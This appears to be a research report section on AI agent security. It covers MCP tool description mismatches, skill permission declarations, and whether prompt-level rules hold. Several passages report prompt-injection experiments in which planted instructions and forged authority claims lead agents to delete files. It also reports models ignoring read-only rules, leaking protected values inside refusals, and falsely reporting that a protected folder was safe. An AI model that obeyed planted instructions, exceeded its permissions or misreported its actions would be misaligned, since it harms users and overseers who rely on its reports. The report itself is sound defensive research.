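When Stevens and colleagues asked participants which asset their work depended on most, 16 of the 18 technicians named a digital security tool, such as a firewall or server. Four of the six participants in support roles named something less tangible, such as relationships, funding or policies. Some of this difference must come from their jobs. But four participants also concluded that the organisation relied too much on personal relationships where it should have had written policies, and two of them recommended turning informal arrangements into formal agreements. The exercise revealed unwritten understandings, but the researchers didn't test whether colleagues then described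 them in the same way.

The shop could test this with little effort. Before anyone writes the refund record, it could ask the developers, the payments manager and the support staff separately whether the agent may make two $30 refunds on one ticket, and what should happen if a refund times out. It could ask similar questions a month after they have agreed on the record. If their answers already matched at the start, the record would add little here.

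A diagram alone would be a poor basis for such an agreement. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, argue that data flow diagrams represent four things inadequately: security concepts, data, levels of abstraction and deployment. This is a position paper with illustrations, not an experiment, but the support agent has an example of each:

- An arrow from the refund tool to the payment service doesn't show that a $50 limit applies.
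- The label "refund request" doesn't reveal that the amount comes from the model and the ticket number from the runtime.
- One circle for the runtime can hide several separate checks.
- Nothing in the drawing shows which programs hold the payment key.

Sion and colleagues want a dedicated language for threat modelling, but acknowledge that it could make the method harder to adopt. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, worry that adding more meaning to the diagrams would make them less simple. Sion and Shostack both co-wrote that paper, so this isn't a dispute between two camps. Schneider and colleagues favour richer diagrams because most of their students liked the annotated ones, but their study had no group with plain diagrams, and some students didn't understand all the annotations. A small team may find it simplest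 to keep the diagram plain and put the limit, the source of each value and the list of key holders in a boundary record.

### How often agent projects write security rules down

Many agent projects publish little that resembles such a record. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public information on 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and gave developers four weeks to correct the results. They found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and impact (eight per agent). Gaps were most common for enterprise agents (69 of 104 entries) and browser agents (24 of 40), and less common for chat agents (42 of 96).

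Developers documented sandboxing or another form of isolation for nine of the 30 agents. For another nine, Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails. Only four agents had a system card (a published safety report) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. These figures cover only what outsiders can read, and a company may have a thorough internal threat model that it doesn't publish. Only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries.

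Many public code repositories contain a file called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which a coding agent loads at the start of each session for instructions about the project. For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 of these files and classified a sample of 332 by hand. Testing appeared in 75.9% of the sample and architecture in 68.1%, but security in only 14.8%.

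Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, searched 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files for individual security rules and found 870, spread over 201 repositories. That is about 42% of the files, much more than the 14.8% that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found, but Yan counted any instruction whose violation could cause harm. That includes "commit and push only when asked", which Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues might well have classified as part of the development process. Yan's search also missed about a third of the eligible rules in a hand-checked sample, so the true share of files with at least one rule could be higher. The typical repository with any rules had only two.

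Most of these rules have no ready-made enforcement. Yan checked whether Claude Code, the coding agent that reads these files, has a built-in control that enforces the whole rule without extra programming. About 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match. For example, a developer can block one named command, but no built-in control can inspect a file for secrets before the agent commits it. Built-in controls also can't enforce rules that depend on the state of another system, which would include the shop's limit on a ticket's total. Some teams may enforce such rules with their own code, which Yan didn't examine. A developer can't tell from the file whether anything enforces a rule.

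Developers do at least maintain these files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 59% to 67% had changed more than once, depending on the coding agent, with changes typically one to three days apart. This suggests that written descriptions need not be forgotten, although a file that an agent reads every day may get more attention than a page on the company wiki. But additions far outnumbered deletions, 78 to 19 in a sample of 100, so an obsolete rule could easily stay in the file for a long time.

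These files tell a coding agent how to work on a project. They do not record the trust boundaries of an agent that the project is building, and a repository without such a file may have good security documents elsewhere. The surveys show that developers often leave security out of their instructions to coding agents, but they do not measure how many teams have documented their own agent's trust boundaries.

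### An experiment that would settle the question for agents

An experiment on agents would need reviewers who search real code for real flaws. Researchers could restore past versions of several agents that had known permission errors, and have someone who doesn't know about the errors write the boundary records. The errors should include general flaws, such as a page with no login, and violations of rules specific to one product, such as a refund limit that the code checks for only one request at a time.

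The comparison has to separate the benefit of knowing the product's rules from the benefit of the rest of the record. Four randomly assigned groups would do this:

| Given to reviewers besides the code | What better results than with code alone would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (The baseline) |
| The product's rules, in one sentence each | Knowing the intended rules helps |
| A diagram extracted from the code | A summary of the code helps, even without any statement of intent |
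| Full boundary records | The rules, enforcement points, failure behaviour and tests help as a package |

For each reviewer, the researchers would record the known flaws found, the false alarms and the time spent. They should also give some reviewers outdated records that describe a check a later change removed. If those reviewers missed the resulting flaw more often than reviewers with only the code, the researchers could weigh that harm against the benefits of the records.

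This would take many more people than Schneider and colleagues had. Suppose 40% of reviewers find a certain flaw from the code alone and 60% find it with the record. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 95 reviewers in each group. Having each reviewer search for several flaws would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because a reviewer who is good at finding one flaw is probably good at finding others. The researchers should recruit experienced engineers as well as newcomers, since Stevens and colleagues' results suggest that people who already think this way may gain less.

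The researchers could run the same comparison with language models as the reviewers at much lower cost, but they couldn't assume the results would apply to people. They would also have to log whether the model opened the record. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study of contribution rules in open-source projects. In that study, agents that weren't reminded to open the policy file did so in only 12 of 347 runs.

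Adding text can also make a model perform worse. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes a test at ETH Zurich in which project instruction files tended to lower coding agents' success on Python tasks and raised costs by over 20%. In other evaluations listed in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, such files helped or made no measurable difference. All of these results come from coding tasks, so they are only a reason to test security reviews separately.

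If reviewers who had only the one-sentence rules did as well as those with full records, the shop could keep a short list of rules beside its Cedar policy and stop maintaining the other fields. If the full records helped reviewers find bypasses such as the retry worker, the list of programs that hold the payment key would be worth keeping up to date.

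## How often declared permissions and tool descriptions differ from the code

Few teams publish anything like a boundary record, but almost every tool or skill that an agent loads comes with some text about what it does. If that text were reliable, a reviewer could use it as a rough boundary record for third-party code. In 2026, three research groups compared such text with the code. They found substantial mismatches in about 13% of MCP servers, inconsistent descriptions for about 11% of the tools that had a description, and omissions in 59% of the few skill listings that declare any permissions. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

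### What tools and skills declare

Suppose the shop replaces its own refund tool with one that its payment company offers through an MCP server. When the support agent connects, the server sends the tool's name, a schema of its arguments, and a description, such as "Refunds an order after a manager approves it". The payment company's developers write all three. The model uses them to decide whether to call the tool, but it can't see the code to confirm that a refund requires a manager's approval, and MCP doesn't check that the code matches the description.

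The developers can also add four labels, called annotations in MCP, for the agent runtime. If they leave one out, the standard's default is the more dangerous value.

| Annotation | What it tells the runtime | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | It can change things |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | They can |
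| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | It isn't |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | It does |

A skill's author can list tools in an optional field called `allowed-tools`, at the top of the skill's main file. The skills specification defines the field as a list of tools pre-approved to run, although the name suggests a limit. In Claude Code, for example, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user to confirm, and it can still call all the others. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the specification defines no enforcement for the field and that runtimes differ in whether they act on it.

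None of these declarations restricts anything by itself. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, tested this with a small MCP server. Its one dangerous tool, which deleted notes, was annotated as destructive but had no other protection. Under default settings, one coding agent and four developer toolkits deleted a note without asking anyone. The researchers then planted an instruction in the text that the toolkits' models read, telling them to delete a second note. Some models ignored the instruction, but all 180 attempts by those that followed it succeeded.

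### What MCP's maintainers expect of annotations

In the blog post that calls annotations hints, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers write that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted applications to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the standard requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each application decide how much weight to give them.

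The maintainers still see uses for labels on these terms. A runtime could skip the confirmation step for a read-only tool from a trusted server. A company that runs its own servers could feed the labels into a policy engine along with other signals. The maintainers suggest that anyone proposing a new annotation ask whether it is a hint or a contract. An annotation that is useful only when true is a contract and belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

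By that test, the shop's refund limit is clearly a contract. `idempotentHint` is harder to classify. As an example of its use, the maintainers describe a runtime that retries a failed call because the tool is labelled safe to repeat. If the payment company's developers wrongly gave the refund tool that label, a runtime that relied on it could refund a customer twice after a timeout.

Few runtimes use tool annotations. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source agent applications and toolkits, and in 39 of them, annotating a tool as destructive changed nothing. Seven of the 41 ask the user before ordinary tool calls regardless of the annotation, and 32 have no approval step by default. Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses annotations to decide whether to ask for approval.

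Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every runtime asked the user about any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. They paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of the 41 runtimes. Under current defaults, 74.9% of these pairs have no enforced human approval. The new rule would reduce that share to 5.4%. The remaining pairs would be those where the destructive tool is labelled as safe.

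The 5.4% is therefore a rough measure of how often annotations contradict the code of destructive tools. It rises to at least 10.6% when the researchers include tools that their search missed. But language models did most of the classifying, and human annotators thought a few of the "destructive" actions, such as renaming a project, were reversible. Some of the annotations counted as wrong may therefore be right. For tools that looked dangerous but turned out not to be, the rule would also raise the share of pairs in which someone has to approve the call from 19.9% to 82.4%.

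Publishers may fill in all of a tool's annotations without much thought. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from servers in MCP's official registry. They found at least one annotation on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher accounted for 45.0% of the collection and set all four annotations on every tool. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one annotation fell to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all tools were annotated as destructive. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call the tools or read their code, so they couldn't tell how many of the annotations were accurate.

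The maintainers have since set up an interest group to consider the future of annotations. According to its charter on the Model Context Protocol website, the group is to consider whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether a tool's results should have them too. It can only make recommendations.

### Server documentation compared with code

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, made the largest comparison of documentation with code, covering 10,240 MCP servers. Their tool, MCPDiff, works in four steps:

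1. A parser extracts the functions in a server's code and the calls between them. It treats every function that no other function calls as an entry point, and follows the chain of calls from there.
2. A language model lists the features that each chain implements. It also lists the features mentioned in the server's README and manifest, the files that introduce the project to people.
3. The tool converts both lists into vectors, which are rows of numbers that represent meaning, and matches features whose vectors are similar.
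4. It calculates how well the documented features cover the features in the code.

MCPDiff ignores features that the documents mention but the code lacks, because Li and colleagues were looking for hidden behaviour.

| Match between documents and code | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

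Li and colleagues describe the servers in the bottom two rows, "around 13%" (13.6% from their counts), as substantially mismatched. This share depends heavily on the 80% cut-off, since counting every server without a full match would give 48%.

Some of the undocumented features were serious. One server gave access to a stock-trading service, but its documentation left out the functions that place and cancel orders. Another server's documentation described a read-only connection to GitHub, but the code contained a function that changes user information.

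Descriptions fully matched the code for 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, but for only 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. This may be because popular servers have more functions than their developers want to list in a README. Results also differed by marketplace. On one, 22% of servers fell into the bottom two groups, compared with 11% on another.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The model reads tool descriptions rather than the README. The trading server's order functions might each have an accurate description, which would tell the model about them even though the person who installed the server didn't know. Some entry points may also not be tools, since a leftover function that nothing calls would still count as an entry point. Li and colleagues report no test of MCPDiff's accuracy against human judgement.

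### Tool descriptions compared with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined the text that the model does read. They treat a tool as a pair (D, C), where D is its name, schema and description, and C is its code. Φ stands for what the tool does, and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as files it writes or data it sends. Each can be claimed in D or actual in C. A tool is inconsistent if

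Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

A missing feature violates the condition on functions just as a hidden one does. The condition on effects requires only that every actual effect be among the claimed ones. Shi and colleagues divide violations of these conditions into seven types, shown here with invented tools for the support agent.

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Looks up an order" | Also searches the orders of a sister shop |
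| Overclaimed functionality | "Refunds an order after a manager approves it" | Refunds the order without asking anyone |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Looks up an order" | Deletes the order |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Handles orders" | Looks up one order |
| Resource overconsumption | "Looks up an order" | Copies the whole database first |
| State mutation | "Looks up an order" | Changes who may read the order file |
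| Data leakage | "Looks up an order" | Also sends the customer's address to an advertiser |

DCIChecker first finds each tool in a server's Python code. It collects the tool's main function, the project's own functions called within three levels of it, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then compares this code with the tool's description.

DCIChecker prompts the model to judge whether the description and code are consistent, and separately to judge whether they are inconsistent. If both answers give the same label, including the type of mismatch, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, it prompts the model a third time to weigh the two sets of reasons and decide.

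Shi and colleagues designed it this way because language models' answers tend to follow the framing of a question. They labelled 400 pairs of descriptions and code by hand and found 197 inconsistent. The effect on these 400 pairs was large.

| Prompts used | Inconsistent pairs found, out of 197 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent?" only | 93 | 4 |
| "Inconsistent?" only | 197 | 53 |
| Both, with arbitration | 192 | 8 |

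The two prompts disagreed on 153 of the 400 pairs. A team that asks a language model whether its code matches a boundary record should probably use both forms of the prompt too.

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 2,214 servers with 19,200 tools. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare with the code leaves 17,030, of which 11.2% were flagged. DCIChecker flagged at least one tool on 775 servers, or 35%.

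Overclaimed functionality was the most common type, at 35.4% of cases. The four kinds of mismatched functionality made up 75.2% in total, and undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%.

Overclaiming, where a tool does less than its description promises, can mean that a safety check is missing. According to its description, one real tool for placing orders on a financial exchange asks the user for explicit approval first, but the code submits the order directly. A reviewer who copied that description into a boundary record would record an enforcement point that doesn't exist. MCPDiff would ignore this mismatch, because the approval step is in the description but not in the code.

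Other tools crossed a boundary that their descriptions did not mention. One was described as converting local PDF files, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed to repeat a message back to the user, but it also added a secret key from the server's settings.

### How many mismatches DCIChecker misses

Shi and colleagues report that DCIChecker finds 97% of inconsistent pairs (its recall). That figure is correct for their test set but too high for MCP servers in general. The test set contained 200 pairs that DCIChecker had judged inconsistent and 200 that it had judged consistent. Checking by hand, they found 8 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. The 5 errors were inconsistent pairs that DCIChecker had missed. In the full collection, it judged about eight times as many pairs consistent as inconsistent, so missed pairs would make up a larger share of all inconsistent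 pairs than they do in the test set.

The following calculation is this report's own. It applies the two error rates to all 17,030 valid pairs.

| DCIChecker's verdict | Valid pairs | Share that is really inconsistent | Estimated inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 1,907 | 192 of 200 (96%) | 1,831 |
| Consistent | 15,123 | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 378 |
| Total | 17,030 | | 2,209 |

Recall ≈ 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

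DCIChecker would therefore miss about one inconsistent tool in six, compared with one in 40 on the test set. The estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.5% error rate is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which corresponds to a recall between 68% and 94%. The calculation also raises the estimated share of inconsistent tools from 11.2% to about 13% of valid pairs. The 96% precision doesn't change, so developers still have good reason to take DCIChecker's warnings seriously.

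The same test set exaggerates DCIChecker's advantage over MCPDiff. DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 inconsistent pairs and Shi and colleagues' own version of MCPDiff found 90, but those 192 pairs were in the test set because DCIChecker had flagged them.

A fairer comparison uses 280 descriptions that the researchers deliberately made inconsistent, 40 for each of seven types of inconsistency. DCIChecker found 263 of them and MCPDiff found 112. On data leakage, which MCPDiff was built to find, DCIChecker found all 40 and MCPDiff found 38. DCIChecker did worst on ambiguous descriptions, where it found 26 of 40.

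### Why 13% and 35% don't conflict

The percentage in Shi and colleagues' June study is almost three times the one in Li and colleagues' February study, but we can't tell from these two figures whether the problem grew that much or whether one group was wrong.

Both figures are shares of servers, but the two groups counted servers differently. Li and colleagues counted a server if its documents covered less than 80% of the features in its code. Shi and colleagues counted a server if even one tool's description was inconsistent with its code, so their 35% would include a server with 30 accurate descriptions and one poor one. Shi and colleagues read each tool's own description, while MCPDiff read the project's introductory files. Shi and colleagues examined only Python servers.

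Comparing the 13% of servers with the 11.2% of tools is not sensible, even though the numbers are close, because mismatches cluster. Of the servers that Shi and colleagues examined, 183 (about 8%) contained 60% of the inconsistent tools.

MCPDiff also differs from DCIChecker in ignoring overclaiming, the type of mismatch that DCIChecker found most often. Without the overclaimed cases, Shi and colleagues' count of flagged tools would fall from 1,907 to about 1,230, or 7% of valid pairs. The 35% is probably the most useful of these figures for a reviewer, because it suggests that about one server in three needs at least one correction before its descriptions can go into a boundary record.

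### What skills declare and what they can do

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the `allowed-tools` field with the rest of the skill for 6,309 listings on two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. A language model read every file in each skill to identify its capabilities. It found evidence that half the listings could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could read credentials.

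Pandey and colleagues' software could read the headers of 6,061 listings, of which only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. For those 770, the researchers compared the declared tools with the capabilities they had found, using five kinds of capability that could appear in both.

| Result of the comparison | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| The list omits a capability that the skill has | 300 | 39% |
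| The list includes a capability that the skill doesn't need | 147 | 19% |
| Both | 157 | 20% |
| The list matches | 166 | 22% |

In total, 457 listings, or 59%, understate what the skill can do (first and third rows combined). Authors mostly left out shell commands and network access, and mostly added file reading that the skill didn't need. The researchers excluded credentials from the comparison because the field has no way to declare access to them, so every skill that uses credentials would have counted as understated.

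Authors on ClawHub declared tools more often, in 17.7% of listings compared with 9.9% on skillsmp. But 88% of the ClawHub declarations were understated, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Encouraging authors to fill in the field wouldn't necessarily produce accurate information.

"Understated" is a harsh word for some of these lists, because the field is for pre-approving tools and authors aren't asked for a complete inventory. If a skill reads sales figures and then runs a script, its author might list only file reading so that the user still has to confirm the script. Pandey and colleagues would count that cautious list as understated, though they acknowledge that an omission leaves the confirmation prompts in place. The 304 listings with unnecessary entries are more worrying in this respect, because each such entry can remove a prompt. Omissions will still mislead a reviewer who reads the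 field as a summary of what a skill can do.

The measurement has weaknesses too. Pandey and colleagues work with Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner, and they had no outside set of correct answers to test it against. Their main human checks looked at whether skills were malicious, not whether the capability labels were right. Sandbox runs gave some support. In those runs, 91 of the declaring skills used a capability that the field can express, and 54 of those used one they had not listed. However, most skills ran only once and without a control, so some of the activity may have come from the agent running them.

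The sample was also not random. It left out the most popular skills and those nobody uses, and one publisher contributed 266 listings. The 59% applies only to skills with a declaration, so it doesn't mean that most skills misstate their permissions. Understated declarations make up about 7.5% of the listings with a readable header, and nearly all the rest have no declaration.

### The opposite error on Android

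Earlier research mostly found the reverse, that software declared more permissions than it needed. On Android, an app can't use a protected function unless its developer has requested the matching permission. In 2011, Felt and colleagues examined Android apps with a tool called Stowaway and found that developers requested permissions their apps didn't need. Pandey and colleagues cite similar findings for browser extensions and Amazon Alexa voice apps.

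They attribute the difference to enforcement. If an Android developer forgets a permission, the app fails the first time it needs that permission, so the developer notices and adds it. An unnecessary permission causes no failure and can stay in the list for years. With skills, a missing entry causes at most an extra confirmation prompt, and the skill still works, so the author has little reason to notice.

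This explanation is convincing for why omissions survive, but it doesn't explain why most declarations on ClawHub were understated and most on skillsmp were not, since the field is equally unenforced on both marketplaces. The vocabulary may account for part of the difference, because an author can easily name file reading, whereas network access may be buried in a script that the skill runs. The comparison with Android also depends on treating `allowed-tools` as a list of permissions, which it is not.

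If enforcement is the main cause, a runtime that enforces declarations, as SkillGuard does, should push skill authors to request more permissions than they need. That would still help reviewers, who can see an unnecessary permission in the list and question it, but have to read the code to find an omission. ChatGPT's old plugin system is a precedent for binding declarations. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, each plugin had a manifest listing all its operations, and the model couldn't reach any others.

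### How the text and the code come apart

None of the three studies measured why mismatches happen, but some causes are easy to see. If a developer using MCP's Python software development kit doesn't write a tool description, the kit uses the function's docstring, the comment at the top that explains the code to other programmers. That comment may be too vague for a model choosing between tools. If there is no docstring either, the tool has no description, which Shi and colleagues think may explain some of the 2,170 tools without one.

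Descriptions also stop matching the code when a developer changes a function without updating its description, or describes a planned feature that never gets written. The second explanation would fit the large share of tools whose descriptions claim more than the code does. Developers probably repeat mistakes within a project out of habit or by reusing templates. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two-thirds of those tools had the type of mismatch that was most common on their server.

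Some inaccurate descriptions may also be deliberate, since someone who wants an agent to run harmful code has a reason to describe it as something ordinary. It is unclear how often this happens. Pandey and colleagues' scanner judged 338 of the 6,309 skill listings malicious or suspicious, and about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools openly published as such. These are a model's verdicts on skills, so they are weak evidence about MCP servers, but they suggest that most inaccurate declarations are not attacks.

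A skill can also handle data in unexpected ways without anyone intending harm. In *SkillPrivus*, Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026) examined 563 public skills that handle personal data and flagged at least one potential privacy violation in 307 of them. One skill was advertised as a way for users to talk to their Apple Health data, but its instructions sent health questions to an outside company that the description never mentioned. Their definition of a violation is broader than a mismatch between description and behaviour, because it also covers inappropriate practices that a skill describes accurately. People also disagree about what is appropriate. Their tool agreed with human annotators on 83.2% of individual judgements, but agreement beyond chance was only modest (κ = 0.35).

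The right remedy depends on whether the mismatch is a mistake or deliberate. Shi and colleagues recommend that developers update descriptions together with the code, and that registries check the two against each other before publishing a tool. These checks should catch honest mistakes, and DCIChecker is precise enough to be practical as an automatic warning. They offer less protection against deliberate deception, because a developer could run the same checker and keep rewriting until the tool passed. Pandey and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a system in which marketplaces produce their own profile of each skill's capabilities and tie it to the version they inspected.

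The shop can't wait for registries to solve this before it connects the payment company's refund tool. It could request a refund in a test account without a manager's approval and see whether the refund goes through. Whatever the result, it should keep the $50 limit in its own runtime, because the payment company can later change the tool without changing the description.

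## Whether a boundary written in the model's instructions holds

A rule written in the model's instructions is better treated as a way to make violations rarer than as a boundary. In experiments from 2026, such rules often worked, and some models followed them almost every time, but results varied widely between models and between requests to the same model. Adding "Never refund more than $50 on a ticket without approval" to the system prompt is still quicker than writing and maintaining code to enforce the limit in the shop's own runtime. Many teams put similar rules in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` and treat them as both documentation and control.

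### Telling the model which tools it may use

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested one of the simplest rules, a list of the tools an agent may call. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, each labelled with an area such as payments or analytics. In 200 adversarial tasks, the request encouraged the model to call a tool from an area outside the agent's role. The model was given between 71 and 182 tools and had to call one.

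Each model did every task under three conditions: with no rule, with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, and with a proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before the model saw it. The table shows how often each model called a forbidden tool.

| Model | No rule | List in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
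| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The violation rates of 48.5% to 68.5% come from prompts that contained no rule, although *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) gives them as the rate under prompt-only control and Uppala's own abstract suggests the same. The middle column shows the rates with a written rule, which cut violations sharply for two of the three models.

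The zeros follow from the design, because the proxy looks up the agent's role and returns only the tools whose labels match it. The model can't pick a tool it never received, and if it invents a tool name, a second check rejects the call. A model that ignored every instruction would get the same score. The result does depend on the labels. If someone at the shop labelled the bulk-refund tool "support", the proxy would offer it to the support agent.

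The middle column may also overstate the problem for Haiku, because the model had to call a tool even when it should have declined. In a follow-up where models could decline, Uppala gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the list in the prompt, Haiku called no tool for 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku may have tended not to call tools in general, since it completed less than a fifth of the legitimate requests.

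### Results on newer models

Two of those three models are small, and all three are now old. Lee and Lee tested nine model configurations, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on a different rule. The models answered questions about trade documents under an agreement to withhold certain fields. In one set-up, the prompt stated this duty, and in another, a gateway deleted the protected fields from tool results before the model read them.

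When the duty was written in the prompt, the model's answer revealed a protected value in 56 of 219 adversarial trials, compared with none when the gateway was used. But one small open-weight model, Qwen3 8B, accounted for 47 of the 56 leaks, in 60 trials. The other eight configurations leaked in 9 of 159 trials, or about 6%, and three of them never leaked. The models handled 219 of 220 ordinary requests correctly in either set-up, so the gateway didn't make the agent less useful.

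In a larger run that relied on the prompt alone, 52 of 895 adversarial trials leaked the protected value. In 27 of those, the model refused the request but quoted the value in its refusal. A team that counted refusals as successes would have missed more than half of the leaks.

The gateway could remove only fields specified in advance. When Lee and Lee tested documents with protected values elsewhere, such as in free text, the gateway let the value through in all seven cases they could score. Filtering the list of tools, as in Uppala's proxy, didn't help with this rule (54 of 219 adversarial trials leaked), because the protected value came from a tool the agent was allowed to use. Filtering couldn't enforce the shop's refund limit either, because the support agent needs the refund tool.

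### Doubting a claim and acting on it anyway

Everything the model reads can affect whether it follows a rule in its prompt, including text that claims the authority to override the rule. A developer might tell the model to examine such claims before acting. Leong (2026) studied this approach in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, using harmless file-deletion tasks in which a record contained a forged claim of authority and a request to delete files.

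The paper's first version, from August 2026, reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. Leong has since withdrawn the conclusion that the model detected the forgery. The scoring program searched for words such as "fabricated", so it also counted responses that found no sign of fabrication as detections. In an exact repeat, GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in all 150 trials, but the two language models judging its responses never both found that it had doubted the claim.

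Leong also ran new trials on ten models, with two versions of the instruction to examine the record first. In the longer version, Leong asked the model whether any claims looked authentic or fabricated, and ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request. Each figure in the table is the number of trials out of 150 in which the model tried to delete the files.

| Model | No instruction to examine | Shorter instruction | Longer instruction |
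|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 150 | 135 | 150 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 150 | 6 | 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 | 10 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models rarely expressed doubt and then deleted the files. Both judges found doubt in 2,508 responses, and only 25 of those (1%) came with a deletion, 18 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven from GPT-4.1-nano. In the other 484 deletions after an instruction, the judges didn't both find doubt, so the more common failure was that the model never questioned the claim.

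Either instruction prevented every deletion for seven of the ten models. GPT-4.1-mini did well with one version and failed completely with the other, so a team can't assume that a sensible-looking instruction will help. An instruction can also make a model more suspicious without improving its judgement. After the shorter one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt even about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 control trials.

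The system prompt in these trials didn't forbid deletion. In a separate test of 15 models, the prompt gave read-only access and prohibited deleting anything. The models tried to delete files in 132 of 7,500 trials, or 1.8%. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132, and twelve models never tried to delete anything.

That is a good result for written rules, but there are several reasons not to rely on it:

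- A zero can mean that the model wouldn't have used the tool anyway. In one version of a follow-up test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview never obeyed the forged requests, but it also carried out none of the 50 deletions that the user had authorised.
- The phrasing of a request matters. In one session, GPT-5.5 deleted files in anywhere from 0% to 100% of trials, depending on how the request was phrased.
- Model names can hide differences. In the same test condition, GPT-4.1 made the deletion call in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 16 of 74 on another.
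- A persistent attacker may do better than a fixed set of tests. An automated search needed at most 50 queries to defeat the strongest prompt defence on GPT-4.1-mini, although 900 queries failed against Claude Sonnet 5.

The agent's own account is poor evidence that it followed a rule. In another experiment, which used simulated files, a stored record included an instruction to preserve one folder, and some models deleted the larger folder that contained it. Of 1,647 such responses, 62% reported a deletion while saying or implying that the protected folder was safe.

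Leong worked alone and has released no code or data with the paper, so other researchers can't yet check these numbers. Leong did withdraw a striking headline result, which is some reason to trust the corrected version more than the first.

### What enforcement outside the model caught and missed

Leong also built two checks outside the model. One verifies a signature on each stored record before the record enters the prompt. The other requires every deletion to have a token that covers only one folder. The runtime issues the token and never shows it to the model.

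In 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, no file outside a token's folder was lost. The signature check rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records before any model ran. In the other 600 trials, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the second check refused every attempt. Leong says the trials tested whether the checks work as designed, and don't estimate how well they would resist a determined attacker.

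A simpler check that compared only the text of file paths would have allowed 34 of the 83 attempts. An enforcement point therefore needs its own tests, even though it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

The checks didn't prevent harm when a properly signed record asked for a deletion inside the permitted folder. The agent deleted the files in 31 of 42 such trials. Nobody wanted the files deleted, but the checks had no basis for refusing because the signature was valid and the token covered the folder. The support agent has the same weakness when it gives $40 to a customer who doesn't deserve it.

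### Which controls in coding agents depend on the model

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026 and sorts the ways of writing a policy by what enforces it. The table groups some of the paper's examples.

| What enforces the rule | Examples | If the model tries to break the rule |
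|---|---|---|
| The operating system | Claude Code's sandbox, built on Seatbelt for macOS and Bubblewrap for Linux | The system blocks the action |
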